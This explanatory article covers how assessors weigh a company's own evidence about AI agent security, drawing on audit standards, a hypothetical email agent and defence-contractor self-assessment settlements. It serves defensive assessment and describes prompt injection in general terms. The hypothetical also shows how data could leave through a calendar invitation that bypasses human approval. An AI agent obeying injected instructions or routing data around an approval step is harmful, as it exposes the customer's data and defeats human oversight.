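# Self-supplied evidence about AI agent security in third-party assessment

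## What is self-supplied evidence about an AI agent's security?

Self-supplied evidence about an AI agent's security is any statement, document, record or test result that a company gives to an outside assessor examining its agent. Examples include a software vendor's answers to a customer's security questionnaire, its written policies, its system logs and the results of its own attack tests. The assessor may be a customer's security team, an audit firm or a government institute, and must judge the agent largely from material that the company chose and prepared.

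### The agent and the system around it

An AI agent is software in which a generative AI model, usually a large language model, decides on actions and carries them out. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines such a system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and so a range of actions. A tool might send an email, query a database or run code. Some agents work with little or no human oversight.

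Agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software, such as faulty login checks, and add some that come from the model. The best known is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads while working, and the model acts on them as if its user had typed them. CAISI also lists backdoors planted in the model, and models that nobody has tampered with but that meet their stated objective in a harmful way. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to the notice widely agreed that these threats are new and that established security practice still applies to them, but only after adaptation.

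The damage a security failure can do depends on more than the model. If the same model runs in two products, one that can only draft replies for a person to send and one that can issue refunds, an injected instruction that the model follows produces a strange draft in the first and loses money in the second. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) therefore assesses the configured system, which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, controls and operating context. Its argument uses a formula in which the expected loss from a given kind of failure is the probability of the failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm once the controls have acted, times the expected severity of that harm. Tests of the model alone help estimate the first term, but a sandbox or an approval step mostly changes the second, which nobody can measure without the rest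 of the system. R-BED as a whole is one researcher's proposal and has not been empirically validated, but this formula follows from the chain rule of probability.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach the same view from auditing practice in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They note that a company can materially change the risk without changing the model, by enabling one new tool or loosening a filter, and that components that look safe individually may be unsafe in combination.

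The usual controls mostly come from older security practice. An allow-list names the tools the agent may call, and software rejects every other call. Least privilege means each tool gets only the access its job needs, so a tool for reading customer records cannot also change them. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where code can run without reaching the company's files or the network. Human approval blocks an action until a person approves it. Logging records what the agent did, and monitoring means a person or a program watches for trouble and raises an alarm.

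It is less settled whether a safeguard inside the model counts as a control. CAISI counts measures that make a model more resistant to prompt injection as model-level controls, and prompt engineering as a system-level control. Srivastava uses the term only for mechanisms outside the model's own judgment. There is a good reason for this stricter definition. A system prompt that forbids the agent to write to outsiders is text, and an attacker's text may override it, whereas a mail server with a blocking rule stops the message however persuasive the attacker was. Both safeguards are worth having, but an assessor can inspect the server's rule directly and can only measure how often the model resists attacks.

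### A hypothetical email agent

Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that a vendor sells an email agent to sales teams. It reads a salesperson's inbox, looks up customers, works out quotes and answers routine messages. Before a customer connects the agent to its mail system, an assessor examines it, and the vendor makes five claims:

1. The agent can call only six listed tools: search the mailbox, read a message, send a message, look up a customer record, create a calendar entry, run a script.
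2. The agent's code runs in a sandbox without internet access.
3. Messages to people outside the customer's company need human approval.
4. The system logs every tool call.
5. The agent follows fewer than 1% of the injected instructions on a stated test set.

The scripts have no internet access, but the agent as a whole must be able to send data out, since it sends email. If an injected instruction asks for the price list to go to a competitor, the approval step has to stop it. Whether it does depends on what the vendor counts as a message. If a calendar invitation to an outside address doesn't count, the price list can leave in the invitation's description field while the approval claim remains true.

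The claim about injected instructions is statistical, so an agent that follows none in testing may still follow some in use. If the agent follows none of *n* injected instructions, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That is about 3% for 100 clean trials, and Srivastava calculates that it takes 299 to bring the bound below 1%. These bounds apply in use only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the agent will meet, and attackers do not draw their attempts from a vendor's test set.

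The assessor should multiply the claimed failure rates together only if there is evidence that the failures are independent. Suppose the model follows 1% of injected instructions, and in a separate exercise salespeople approved 10% of the harmful messages that testers put in their queue. If the two failures were independent, one attack in a thousand would get through. But an email plausible enough to mislead the model may also look plausible to a hurried salesperson. Without evidence of independence, the assessor should use the smaller of the two failure rates, here one in a hundred.

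### Claim, evidence, assessment, certificate

The vendor's five sentences are claims. Evidence is anything that bears on whether they are true, an assessment is the process of judging them, and a certificate is a statement that an independent body may issue at the end. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the steps in order. Someone examines the object against stated requirements by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then uses that evidence to decide whether the object meets the requirements, and issues a statement if it does. Later reviews, called surveillance, help confirm that the statement is still valid. A test report therefore supports the final statement but does not replace it.

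The value of the statement depends on the requirements. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe, because it leaves out the heating element. A certificate for the data centre that hosts the email agent would have the same gap, because it would not cover the approval step.

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or characterising a system or the organisation that runs it. They define an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims.

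The parties also have fixed names in the international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). First-party work is done by the provider of the object, second-party work by someone with an interest in using it, such as a buyer, and third-party work by someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The customer's own security team performs a second-party assessment of the email agent, and an unconnected audit firm performs a third-party one, though both have much the same difficulty with the vendor's material. A consultant acting for the vendor and under its control is still doing first-party work.

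Evidence can be self-supplied even if the vendor didn't produce it. Suppose an independent laboratory tests the email agent and the vendor forwards the report. The report is still self-supplied because the vendor chose to forward it and could have held back a worse one.

### What each form of evidence can show

The table takes each item to be genuine and asks what it could establish at best.

| Form | In the email agent's case | What it can show at best |
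|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answer | "Yes" to a question about approval of outside messages | What the vendor stated on that date |
| Policy | A rule that no developer adds a tool without review | What the vendor has told its staff to do |
| Architecture diagram | A drawing of the sandbox with no route to the internet | The intended design, and whether it would work if built that way |
| Configuration export | A file with six enabled tools | The settings of one installation at the moment of export |
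| Log | Three months of tool calls and approvals | What happened in that period, so far as the system recorded it |
| Internal test report | 3 of 1,000 injected instructions followed | How one version did against attacks that the vendor chose |
| Signed declaration | A director's signature under the five claims | That a named person stands behind them |

Srivastava proposes a ladder of assurance for controls that was not made for these forms of evidence but fits them fairly well. A control is "present" if it exists and somebody has recorded it. It is "designed" once a review finds that it works outside the model's judgment, that the model cannot bypass it and that it fails safe. It is "observed" when measurements under deliberate challenge meet a threshold set in advance, and "verified" when an independent party has checked those measurements. A configuration export can establish that a control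 is present, and a diagram gives a reviewer a starting point for assessing its design. The vendor's own test report can establish "observed" at most, because Srivastava caps a team's measurements of its own controls at that level. A vendor can use questionnaire answers, policies and declarations to claim a level, but they do not establish one.

"Independent" on this ladder is broad enough to include an internal audit department with its own reporting line. For an outside assessor, that department's report is still first-party evidence. It is better than the development team's account of itself, but it comes from the same company.

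Logs cover a period, so they bear on operating effectiveness, meaning whether a control worked day after day rather than whether its design was sound. But three months of ordinary sales email may contain no attack, in which case the log shows that the approval step ran but not whether it would have stopped an attack. A log also cannot establish that the system logs every tool call, because a call that bypassed the logger leaves no entry.

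### Three meanings of "attestation"

Vendors' documents use the word "attestation" for three quite different things.

In the plainest sense, self-supplied evidence is a company's signed statement about itself. For some years, US federal agencies had to obtain one from their software suppliers. On a self-attestation form from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the signatory stated that the company followed secure development practices. Earlier drafts required the signature of a chief executive or chief operating officer, but the final version also allowed a designee to sign, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form*. The White House budget office ended the government-wide requirement in January 2026. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*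 (2026) reports that it did so because the requirement kept agencies from developing their own assurance requirements and took no account of insecure hardware. ISO/IEC uses "attestation" more broadly, for any statement, issued after a decision, that something meets stated requirements. It calls the statement a declaration if the provider issues it and a certification if an independent body does.

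In accounting, an attestation engagement is one in which an independent practitioner examines a matter that another party is responsible for, such as a company's description of its security controls, and reports a conclusion. The company's signed statement is typically one of the inputs.

The third meaning comes from hardware. Some processors can produce a cryptographically signed report of the code and configuration they are running. This report can identify a program, but it doesn't show that the program is safe.

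If the email vendor writes "attested" beside its sandbox claim, a director may have signed a statement, an accountant may have examined the sandbox, or a processor may have reported on the code inside it. The terms "self-declaration", "attestation engagement" and "hardware attestation", respectively, are less ambiguous.

### Why assessors depend on the company's material

Confidentiality is one obstacle for an assessor who distrusts self-supplied evidence and wants to test everything from scratch instead. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the details that matter are legitimately secret, and some would help attackers if they became public. For example, the exact rules of the email agent's filters would help an attacker get past them as much as they would help an assessor check them. CAISI asked its respondents which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities.

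Assessors also rely on developers' evidence because repeating the tests is expensive and requires expertise. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, repeating a developer's tests requires a nearly identical version of the model, full documentation including the exact prompts, a lot of computing time, and sometimes infrastructure that the developer cannot securely share. Results also vary from run to run, and few organisations can do the work. Many assessments are therefore limited to confirmation, in which the assessor examines how the developer tested and whether its conclusions follow, but does not apply its own methods. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing the test design cannot catch errors that arise only when the tests run.

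The Forum's account of the difficulties is not very different from that of Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of organisations that carry out outside assessments. This similarity is a reason not to discount the Forum's account just because it represents companies that outsiders assess. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

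Outsiders cannot establish some facts by testing the agent. An assessor with an account on the email agent can repeatedly send it injected instructions and try to make it call a seventh tool, but these tests will not show whether every call was logged, which employees can switch off the approval step, or whether the test account runs the same version that customers get. The vendor has to supply those facts, or at least give access to the systems that hold them.

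A vendor may not have all the evidence about its own agent. A company that sells an email agent probably uses a model from another developer, so when it tells the assessor about the model's training or resistance to prompt injection, it is passing on the developer's self-supplied evidence. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of such a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

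They propose four levels of assurance for the developers themselves, each relying less on the company's word than the one below. An auditor could rule out material deception only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and, in their view, matches the best current practice. Its inputs still include written representations from the company and the company's own statements about how it trained the model.

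## How much weight do assessors give to evidence from the party they assess?

Financial auditors rely on evidence from the company they examine. The company keeps the ledgers, produces the reports and answers the questions, but the auditor must still reach an opinion that investors can use. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that also inspects auditors' work, sets the rules for doing this at US public companies. A security team that assesses an AI agent doesn't have to follow these rules, but they set out in unusual detail how much weight to give evidence from an interested party.

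### Sufficiency, relevance and reliability

The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, defines sufficiency as the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence as the risk rises and less corroboration as the quality of the evidence improves. But more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so forty questionnaire answers from the email vendor are not much better than four.

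Quality has two parts, relevance and reliability. Relevance is how well the evidence bears on the claim, and it depends partly on the direction of the test. Suppose the vendor claims that the system logs every tool call. An assessor who picks entries from the log and looks for the matching emails will learn whether the log contains invented calls. To find missing calls, the assessor has to start from the sent mail and look for the matching log entries. Both tests use the same two records, but only the second bears on the claim. Relevance also depends on timing and detail. A file of tool settings from March is weak evidence of the settings in August, and a log that gives only daily totals can't show whether a person approved a particular message.

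Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. The PCAOB gives four general comparisons:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone.
- Information from the company is more reliable if the company's controls over that information are effective.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives indirectly.
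- Original documents are more reliable than copies or converted files, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion.

These comparisons can conflict. A screenshot of the sandbox settings sent by an outside consultant comes from an independent source but is an indirect copy, while opening the settings page gives the assessor direct evidence, but from the vendor's own page. The PCAOB assigns no numerical weights, so the auditor must use judgement. I expect most assessors would prefer the settings page, because a screenshot can be old or cropped.

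Some ways of gathering evidence are weaker than others, whatever the source. Auditors classify a security questionnaire as inquiry, which includes both formal written questions and informal conversation. Asking a company's staff about a control is not enough by itself to conclude that the control is effective. Watching staff carry out the control is better, but it covers only that moment, and people may behave differently when watched. A salesperson who approves messages during a demonstration probably reads them more carefully than usual. In reperformance, the auditor carries out the control or procedure independently, for example by rerunning the vendor's attack tests.

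### Data from the company's own systems

Under AS 1105, before relying on information that the company produced, an auditor must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The auditor must also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. The email agent's approval log is accurate if each recorded approval happened, and complete if no outside message is missing.

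Companies also give auditors data they received from others, such as bank records. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), earlier standards did not specify how auditors should handle such data when the company supplied it electronically. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105 now does, for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor must understand the data's original source and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified the data and what effect that had, or test the controls over how the data was handled.

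The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) makes an exception to the second step. The regulator says it will not penalise an auditor for skipping the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that modifications made the data unreliable. The auditor has to base that conclusion on the risk, the importance of the data and the results of other procedures.

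The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) describes three cases:

- A company stores suppliers' PDF invoices exactly as they arrive. Each is a tiny share of low-risk expenses, so the auditor needs no separate test.
- A bank's feed of customer payments passes through the company's accounting system, which converts it. The auditor compares a selection of payments with bank statements already found reliable, or tests the controls over the feed.
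- A company supplies a file of tax rates. The auditor compares them with the rates on the tax authorities' websites as part of the planned work, which also settles whether the file is reliable.

All three have counterparts in agent assessment. A cloud host's records resemble the bank feed if the assessor sees them through the vendor's dashboard. If the vendor quotes the model developer's published test results, the assessor can look them up, as with the tax rates. A laboratory's PDF report may resemble one of the invoices, but if it is the only evidence about prompt injection, it is too important for the exception. In that case, the assessor should ask the laboratory for a copy.

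Paragraph .10A addresses alteration but not selection. If a vendor forwards only the best of three laboratory reports, unaltered, a test for modification will find nothing wrong.

Financial auditors can also check a company's claims against independent records, which agent assessors often lack. A company's bank keeps its own record of the company's cash, so the auditor can compare that record with the company's. A mail provider may have a record of what the email agent sent, but probably only the vendor has a record of who approved each message.

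### What inspectors found

Auditors do not always adequately test the information that companies give them. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) reports that about 17% of comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles contained deficiencies in testing the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information or similar data. A comment form is the first notice to an audit firm that inspectors have observed a deficiency, so the share of all audits with this problem could be much lower than 17%.

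In some cases, the auditors selected items for testing from a list the company supplied, without adequately checking that the list was complete. Even thorough testing of those items can't reveal problems in items left off the list. An assessor would make the same mistake by sampling 50 approvals from a vendor's file of approved messages, because a message that skipped approval would not be in the file.

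Inspectors also repeatedly found that auditors had predicted revenue from reports produced by company systems without checking whether the reports were reliable. The auditors then compared the company's revenue with that prediction, so an error in the underlying data could affect both figures.

The American Accounting Association (2025) reports that the PCAOB's aggregate rate of serious deficiencies was 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. A deficiency counts as serious here if the firm issued its report without enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion. These figures cover deficiencies of every kind, not just problems with company-produced data, but they suggest that explicit rules are not enough to make assessors test what they receive, even when a regulator inspects their work.

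### Signed statements from management

Auditors also collect a letter in which management confirms what it has told them. The chief executive and chief financial officer normally sign the letter, and it carries the date of the audit report. In AS 2805, its standard on management representations, the PCAOB treats these statements as evidence but "not a substitute" for the procedures an auditor needs to have a reasonable basis for an opinion.

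The letter still reduces misunderstandings about what management meant, and it can supply evidence on matters that are hard to test, such as whether management intends to close a line of business. If other evidence contradicts a statement in the letter, the auditor must investigate and consider whether to keep relying on management's other statements. If management refuses to sign, the auditor cannot give an unqualified opinion and will ordinarily either withdraw or decline to give any opinion.

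If an auditor cannot perform a necessary procedure on an important matter, a statement from management cannot replace it, and the auditor must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Suppose the email vendor refuses access to its approval records and instead offers a statement signed by a director. An assessor who followed the audit rule would report the approval claim as unexamined, regardless of the director's seniority.

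None of this depends on the director lying. PCAOB standards require auditors to assume neither honesty nor dishonesty, and even an honest director may not know that a developer exempted calendar invitations from approval last month.

### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 examination, a certified public accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as security, availability and confidentiality. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report includes management's assertion that its description of the system is fair and its controls are suitably designed. In some engagements, management also asserts that the controls operated effectively. The accountant gives an opinion on the same points and, if the engagement covers how the controls operated, describes the tests and their results.

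The company influences such a report before the accountant starts work. Linford & Company's *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports*, a guide from an audit firm, notes that the criteria are fixed but that each organisation chooses its own controls to meet them. The accountant's tests are independent, but management chose the controls being tested and described the system they belong to.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a specified date. A Type 2 report also covers how effectively they operated over a period, commonly 12 months but sometimes as short as six or as long as 18, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. For the email agent's approval step, a Type 1 report could establish that the step would stop outside messages if it ran as designed. Only a Type 2 report could establish that it did so from January to December, and only if the approval step was among the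 controls tested. An excellent Type 2 report that covers only staff logins and backups has no bearing on what the vendor's agent may send.

PCAOB staff list questions for auditors who use such reports, which apply equally to agent assessors. Does the report cover the relevant controls, and what does it exclude? How much time has passed since the period it covers, and have the controls changed? Does it depend on the customer operating its own controls? The last question is easy to overlook. Inspectors found that one auditor had relied on a service company's controls without testing the controls that, according to the report, the auditor's client needed to operate. Similarly, if an agent's approval step works only when the customer has entered a correct list of its own mail domains, the accountant's opinion on the vendor's controls doesn't cover a customer whose list is wrong.

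### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants' conclusions also differ in strength. For reasonable assurance, which is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee, the accountant does enough work to state an opinion in positive terms, such as that the controls operated effectively in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and usually states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem.

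The PCAOB's standards include an example of the negative form, called negative assurance. A bank may want to know whether a company it has lent to has kept to the terms of the loan. The company's auditor can report that nothing in the audit suggested a breach of the terms that concern accounting, adding that finding breaches was not the audit's main purpose. The auditor is not allowed to give this assurance on matters the audit's procedures did not cover.

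This restriction matters for agents because anyone can truthfully report that they know of no successful attack on the email agent, even if they never looked for one. An assessor should give a negative conclusion no more weight than the search behind it supports, and should therefore ask what the search covered.

### Statuses and levels for AI systems

Srivastava's R-BED proposal turns some of these judgements into fixed categories for AI systems. Srivastava gives every material claim one of four statuses:

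- **Supported (bounded):** adequate evidence supports the claim, but only for stated versions, conditions, populations and dates.
- **Refuted:** admissible evidence shows a violation of a required condition or control.
- **Unresolved:** crucial evidence is missing or inadequate, or too uncertain to decide the matter.
- **Not applicable:** a documented justification, open to review, explains why the claim does not apply.

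For a claim about a failure rate, the team must set the maximum tolerable rate before the test. The claim counts as supported only if the result's upper confidence bound does not exceed that maximum.

A separate scale records who produced the evidence. I0 is the team that builds or operates the system, and I1 is another team in the same reporting line. I2 is an independent function in the same organisation with its own reporting line, and I3 is an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. A strict reading of I3 may exclude many paid auditors, since a firm that hopes the vendor will hire it again has some commercial interest in a good result.

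A third scale, the ladder of control assurance with its steps from "present" to "verified", has levels from L0 to L3. The levels are cumulative. A control that the team has reviewed and measured stays at L1 if the measurement misses its threshold. Srivastava requires at least L2, and expects L3, for a control that protects against a severe or irreversible harm. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose grade a whole audit, not a single control.

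Srivastava illustrates the statuses with an invented refund agent. In 25 forced attempts, no refund over the limit goes through. But the 95% interval for the rate of such refunds extends to 13.7%, above the 10% maximum set in advance, so the claim that the server blocks them is unresolved. The team then adds an independent server-side check, and a reviewer outside the build team repeats the test with 60 attempts. None succeeds, and the upper end of the interval falls to 6.0%, so the claim is supported for that build and that period.

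A claim marked "unresolved" may still be false. The refund agent's 25 clean attempts, for example, are compatible with a control that lets through one attempt in ten. If assessors treated unresolved claims as safe, a vendor that suspected its sandbox was leaky would also do better to send no test results than to run a test and report a failure. Srivastava therefore rules out full deployment while a claim tied to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

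Srivastava lists hypotheses for studies that could validate R-BED, but nobody has run these studies. One hypothesis is that reviewers will agree on the statuses more often than chance, and another is that independent testing will find failures that self-assessment misses. The second is plausible and matches the PCAOB's preference for outside sources, but even if it is true, an assessor still wouldn't know how much more weight to give an I2 result than an I0 result. Assessors can use the categories to record why a claim is or isn't believable, but not to measure how likely it is to be true.

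### Submitting the best of five runs

Genuine test results can mislead if the vendor chooses which ones to submit. Suppose an agent fails 5% of trials, and a test suite has 20 independent trials. The probability that the agent passes all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If the vendor runs the suite five times and submits the best run, the probability that the submitted run has no failures is 1 − (1 − 0.36)^5, or about 0.89.

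A much better agent, one that fails 0.1% of trials, passes a single run with probability 0.98. A clean result from a single run is therefore about 2.7 times as likely from the better agent as from the worse one, which makes it modest evidence of quality. With the best of five runs, both agents nearly always produce a clean result, and the ratio falls to about 1.1, so the assessor learns almost nothing from the result even though every trial in the submitted file really happened.

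A single run of 20 trials with no failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate. If the assessor knows the vendor picked the best of five runs but doesn't know how the other four went, the bound rises to about 20%.

To remove the distortion, the vendor has to disclose every run of the suite, including abandoned runs, with all the results and the system version used in each. If the version stayed the same, the assessor can pool all 100 trials. An agent with a 5% failure rate would be expected to fail five of them and would have only a 0.6% chance of passing all 100. If the vendor changed the agent between runs, the assessor should not pool the trials and should ask whether the last run used new attacks. A vendor can keep adjusting an agent until it passes a fixed set of 20 attacks without making it much safer against others.

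The calculation assumes that failures are random from run to run. If the agent always follows a particular injected instruction, rerunning the suite won't produce a clean result. But language models' output often varies between runs, so the problem is realistic.

Under the auditing standard AS 1105, an auditor who tests specially chosen items cannot project the results to the whole population. If a vendor reports only the best of five runs, that run is also a specially chosen item, but the vendor chose it and the assessor may not know about the other four. The vendor could commit in advance to a number of runs, just as Srivastava asks teams to commit to a threshold, but the assessor would still need a way to check that the vendor kept the commitment.

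### The email agent's five claims

The table shows grades for the hypothetical email vendor's claims, based on the evidence a vendor might typically send. All of that evidence is I0 because the team that builds the agent produced it.

| Claim | Typical evidence | Control level | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only six tools | Configuration export | L0 | Unresolved | Evidence that the software rejects a call to a seventh tool |
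| Sandbox without internet access | Architecture diagram | None established | Unresolved | Evidence that the running system matches the drawing |
| Human approval of outside messages | Questionnaire answer and policy | None established | Unresolved | A definition of "message", and evidence that the step blocks one |
| Every tool call logged | Three months of logs | L0 | Unresolved | A comparison with a separate record of the agent's actions |
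| Fewer than 1% of injected instructions followed | Internal report of 3 in 1,000 | Not a control on Srivastava's definition | Unresolved | The number of runs, and the date when the vendor set the 1% threshold |

All five claims are unresolved, although the vendor may have been truthful. The claim about injected instructions is the closest to being supported. Three failures in 1,000 independent trials give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.8%, which is below the claimed 1%. If the vendor can show that it set the threshold beforehand and submitted every run, the claim becomes supported for that version and test set.

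The model's own resistance to attacks protects the customer least, because it depends on how the model responds and not on a barrier outside it. The approval step is such a barrier, but the vendor's only evidence for it is a "yes" answer and a policy. Vendors may send better evidence about the model simply because attack tests produce numbers and nobody has asked them to measure the approval step.

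If the vendor agrees that a calendar invitation counts as a message, a single invitation that reaches an outside address without approval would also refute the approval claim, however many policies support it.

Srivastava allows a customer to restrict an agent, rather than reject it or trust the vendor, while a serious claim is unresolved. A control outside the model must prevent the harm in question, and there must be evidence that the control works. The customer could block the agent's account from sending anything to outside addresses, including calendar invitations, and test the block on its own mail server. The agent could then draft replies and look up customers while the vendor gathers better evidence about its approval step.

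## How often are self-declared security claims wrong, and what makes them more accurate?

There is no good estimate of how often companies' statements about their own security are wrong. The best-documented example is US defence contracting, where companies score their own security and the government later checks some of the scores. In two cases that ended in legal settlements, a company declared a perfect or nearly perfect score, and an outside assessor then scored the company near the bottom of the scale.

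### The self-assessed score

Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They score themselves and enter the result in a Department of Defense database. Under the department's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), the score starts at 110 and loses five, three or one points for each unmet requirement, depending on how much harm could result. The lowest possible score is −203.

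A Pentagon contractor bases its self-assessment on its system security plan, which describes its systems and how it protects them. The Pentagon's methodology gives the resulting score "Low" confidence because the company generated it. Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center* reports that confidence rises to medium if government assessors review the plan and question the company about it, and to high if they check the practices on site. Financial auditors rank evidence in much the same order.

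There is no general pass mark, but the contracts in the cases below required the company to implement the whole list. Reporting a low score in a government database therefore came close to admitting that the company had not done what it agreed to, which gave it a motive to exaggerate. A company can also report too high a score by honest mistake, if it misreads the requirements or trusts a plan that no longer matches its systems.

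### MORSECORP and LOGZONE

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself a security score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, a cybersecurity consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The company admitted these facts when it settled.

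MORSECORP had lost six points by its own declared score and 252 by the consultant's. Since no requirement is worth more than five points, it must have failed at least 51 of the 110. MORSECORP also admitted that it had used an outside company to host its email for more than four years without ensuring that the company met the required security standard. A vendor whose AI agent runs on someone else's servers could easily make the same mistake.

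The second company, LOGZONE in Alabama, paid $507,144 in June 2026. In October 2021 it had declared a "perfect" score of 110, according to the settlement agreement quoted in Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026). The government assessed the company in February 2024 and gave it a score of −170, which is reported in the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. LOGZONE had lost 280 of the 313 available points, or about 89%. Unlike MORSECORP's settlement, LOGZONE's leaves the government's claims as allegations, with no finding of liability.

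Accurate scores going out of date is an unlikely explanation for differences of 246 and 280 points, even though 18 months passed between MORSECORP's two scores and 28 months between LOGZONE's. MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. The government alleges that LOGZONE's failures began in May 2021, five months before it declared the perfect score.

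A score can also describe the wrong system. According to Best Lawyers, the government alleged that the score from Georgia Tech's research corporation was for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment, not the systems that processed defence information. The corporation settled for $875,000 (Department of Justice, *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*). The hypothetical email vendor would do something similar if it tested the approval step on a demonstration installation and then sold customers a version with different settings.

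Some companies have better evidence about their security than they submit. MORSECORP's consultant had already calculated the lower score. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a similar allegation against two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Consultants told them in 2018 and 2024 that dozens of controls were missing. The government calculated that those findings would have produced scores of −59 and 21 if the companies had kept the security plans that a score requires. ILC did not admit liability. An assessor should therefore ask a vendor for every outside review of the agent from the past few years, including any the vendor disagreed with.

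### Why the cases give no error rate

The settlements are a selected sample. Investigators hear about a company because an employee complains or an assessor visits, and prosecutors pursue the cases they think they can win. Large gaps between reported and actual scores make better cases than small ones, and a contractor whose score was accurate never appears in a settlement announcement. The same few settlements could occur whether one score in a hundred is badly inflated or half of them are.

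In May 2026, Merrill Research surveyed 302 contractors about their self-assessed scores in a study commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells cybersecurity compliance services. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. In 2024, the average score was −12 and 94% of contractors had that level of confidence.

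This survey measures what contractors believe, so it can't show how many scores are wrong. The drop in confidence might mean that more companies are guessing, or equally that companies have started to examine their evidence more closely, in which case the less confident companies could have the more accurate scores. Only 67% of respondents had submitted a score, so the confidence figure is based on about 200 companies. A drop of 24 percentage points is too large to be sampling noise if both years' samples were random and of similar size, but the companies that answer such a survey may not be typical. CyberSheath also has a commercial interest in contractors doubting their own assessments.

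The same survey includes reported results of third-party assessments, which come closer to a check on self-declared scores. Among contractors that had been assessed, 63% said they passed at the first attempt, though nearly all had used an outside firm to prepare. Failing doesn't show that a company had declared a false score, because it may have gone into the assessment knowing that it had gaps.

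The nearest thing to government data is a second-hand account in a software company's blog post. Etactics' *CyberAB September Town Hall* summarises a talk by an official from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, the government team that checks contractors. After word spread that the team was carrying out medium-confidence assessments, its staff noticed companies replacing their scores with lower ones. They compared scores from before and after and found that more than 150 had fallen by more than 100 points, including one that went from the best possible score to the worst.

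At least 150 scores were therefore wrong by a wide margin either before or after the change, and the companies had supplied both numbers. Some other scores rose significantly. The official suggested that companies had misunderstood the requirements, which would explain errors in both directions better than dishonesty would. But the account doesn't include the total number of scores, so even this evidence can't be used to calculate an error rate.

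A proper estimate would require independently assessing a random sample of submitted scores, each soon after its submission, and publishing all the differences. A sample of 300 companies would give the share of badly wrong scores to within about six percentage points. The government does not appear to have published such a comparison, although its assessment team has the skills to make one.

### The suspension of third-party assessments

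The Department of Defense had planned to stop relying on contractors' own scores in many contracts. A 2019 report by its Inspector General had found that companies did not consistently implement the requirements, and in 2020 the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to verify that they did. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from the audit agency of the US Congress, describes three levels:

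- **Level 1** covers basic contract information. The company assesses itself each year against 15 requirements.
- **Level 2** covers more sensitive information and all 110 requirements. Some companies may assess themselves, but those that hold defence-related information need an assessment by an accredited outside organisation every three years.
- **Level 3** covers the most critical information and adds 24 requirements. Government assessors do the work.

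At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

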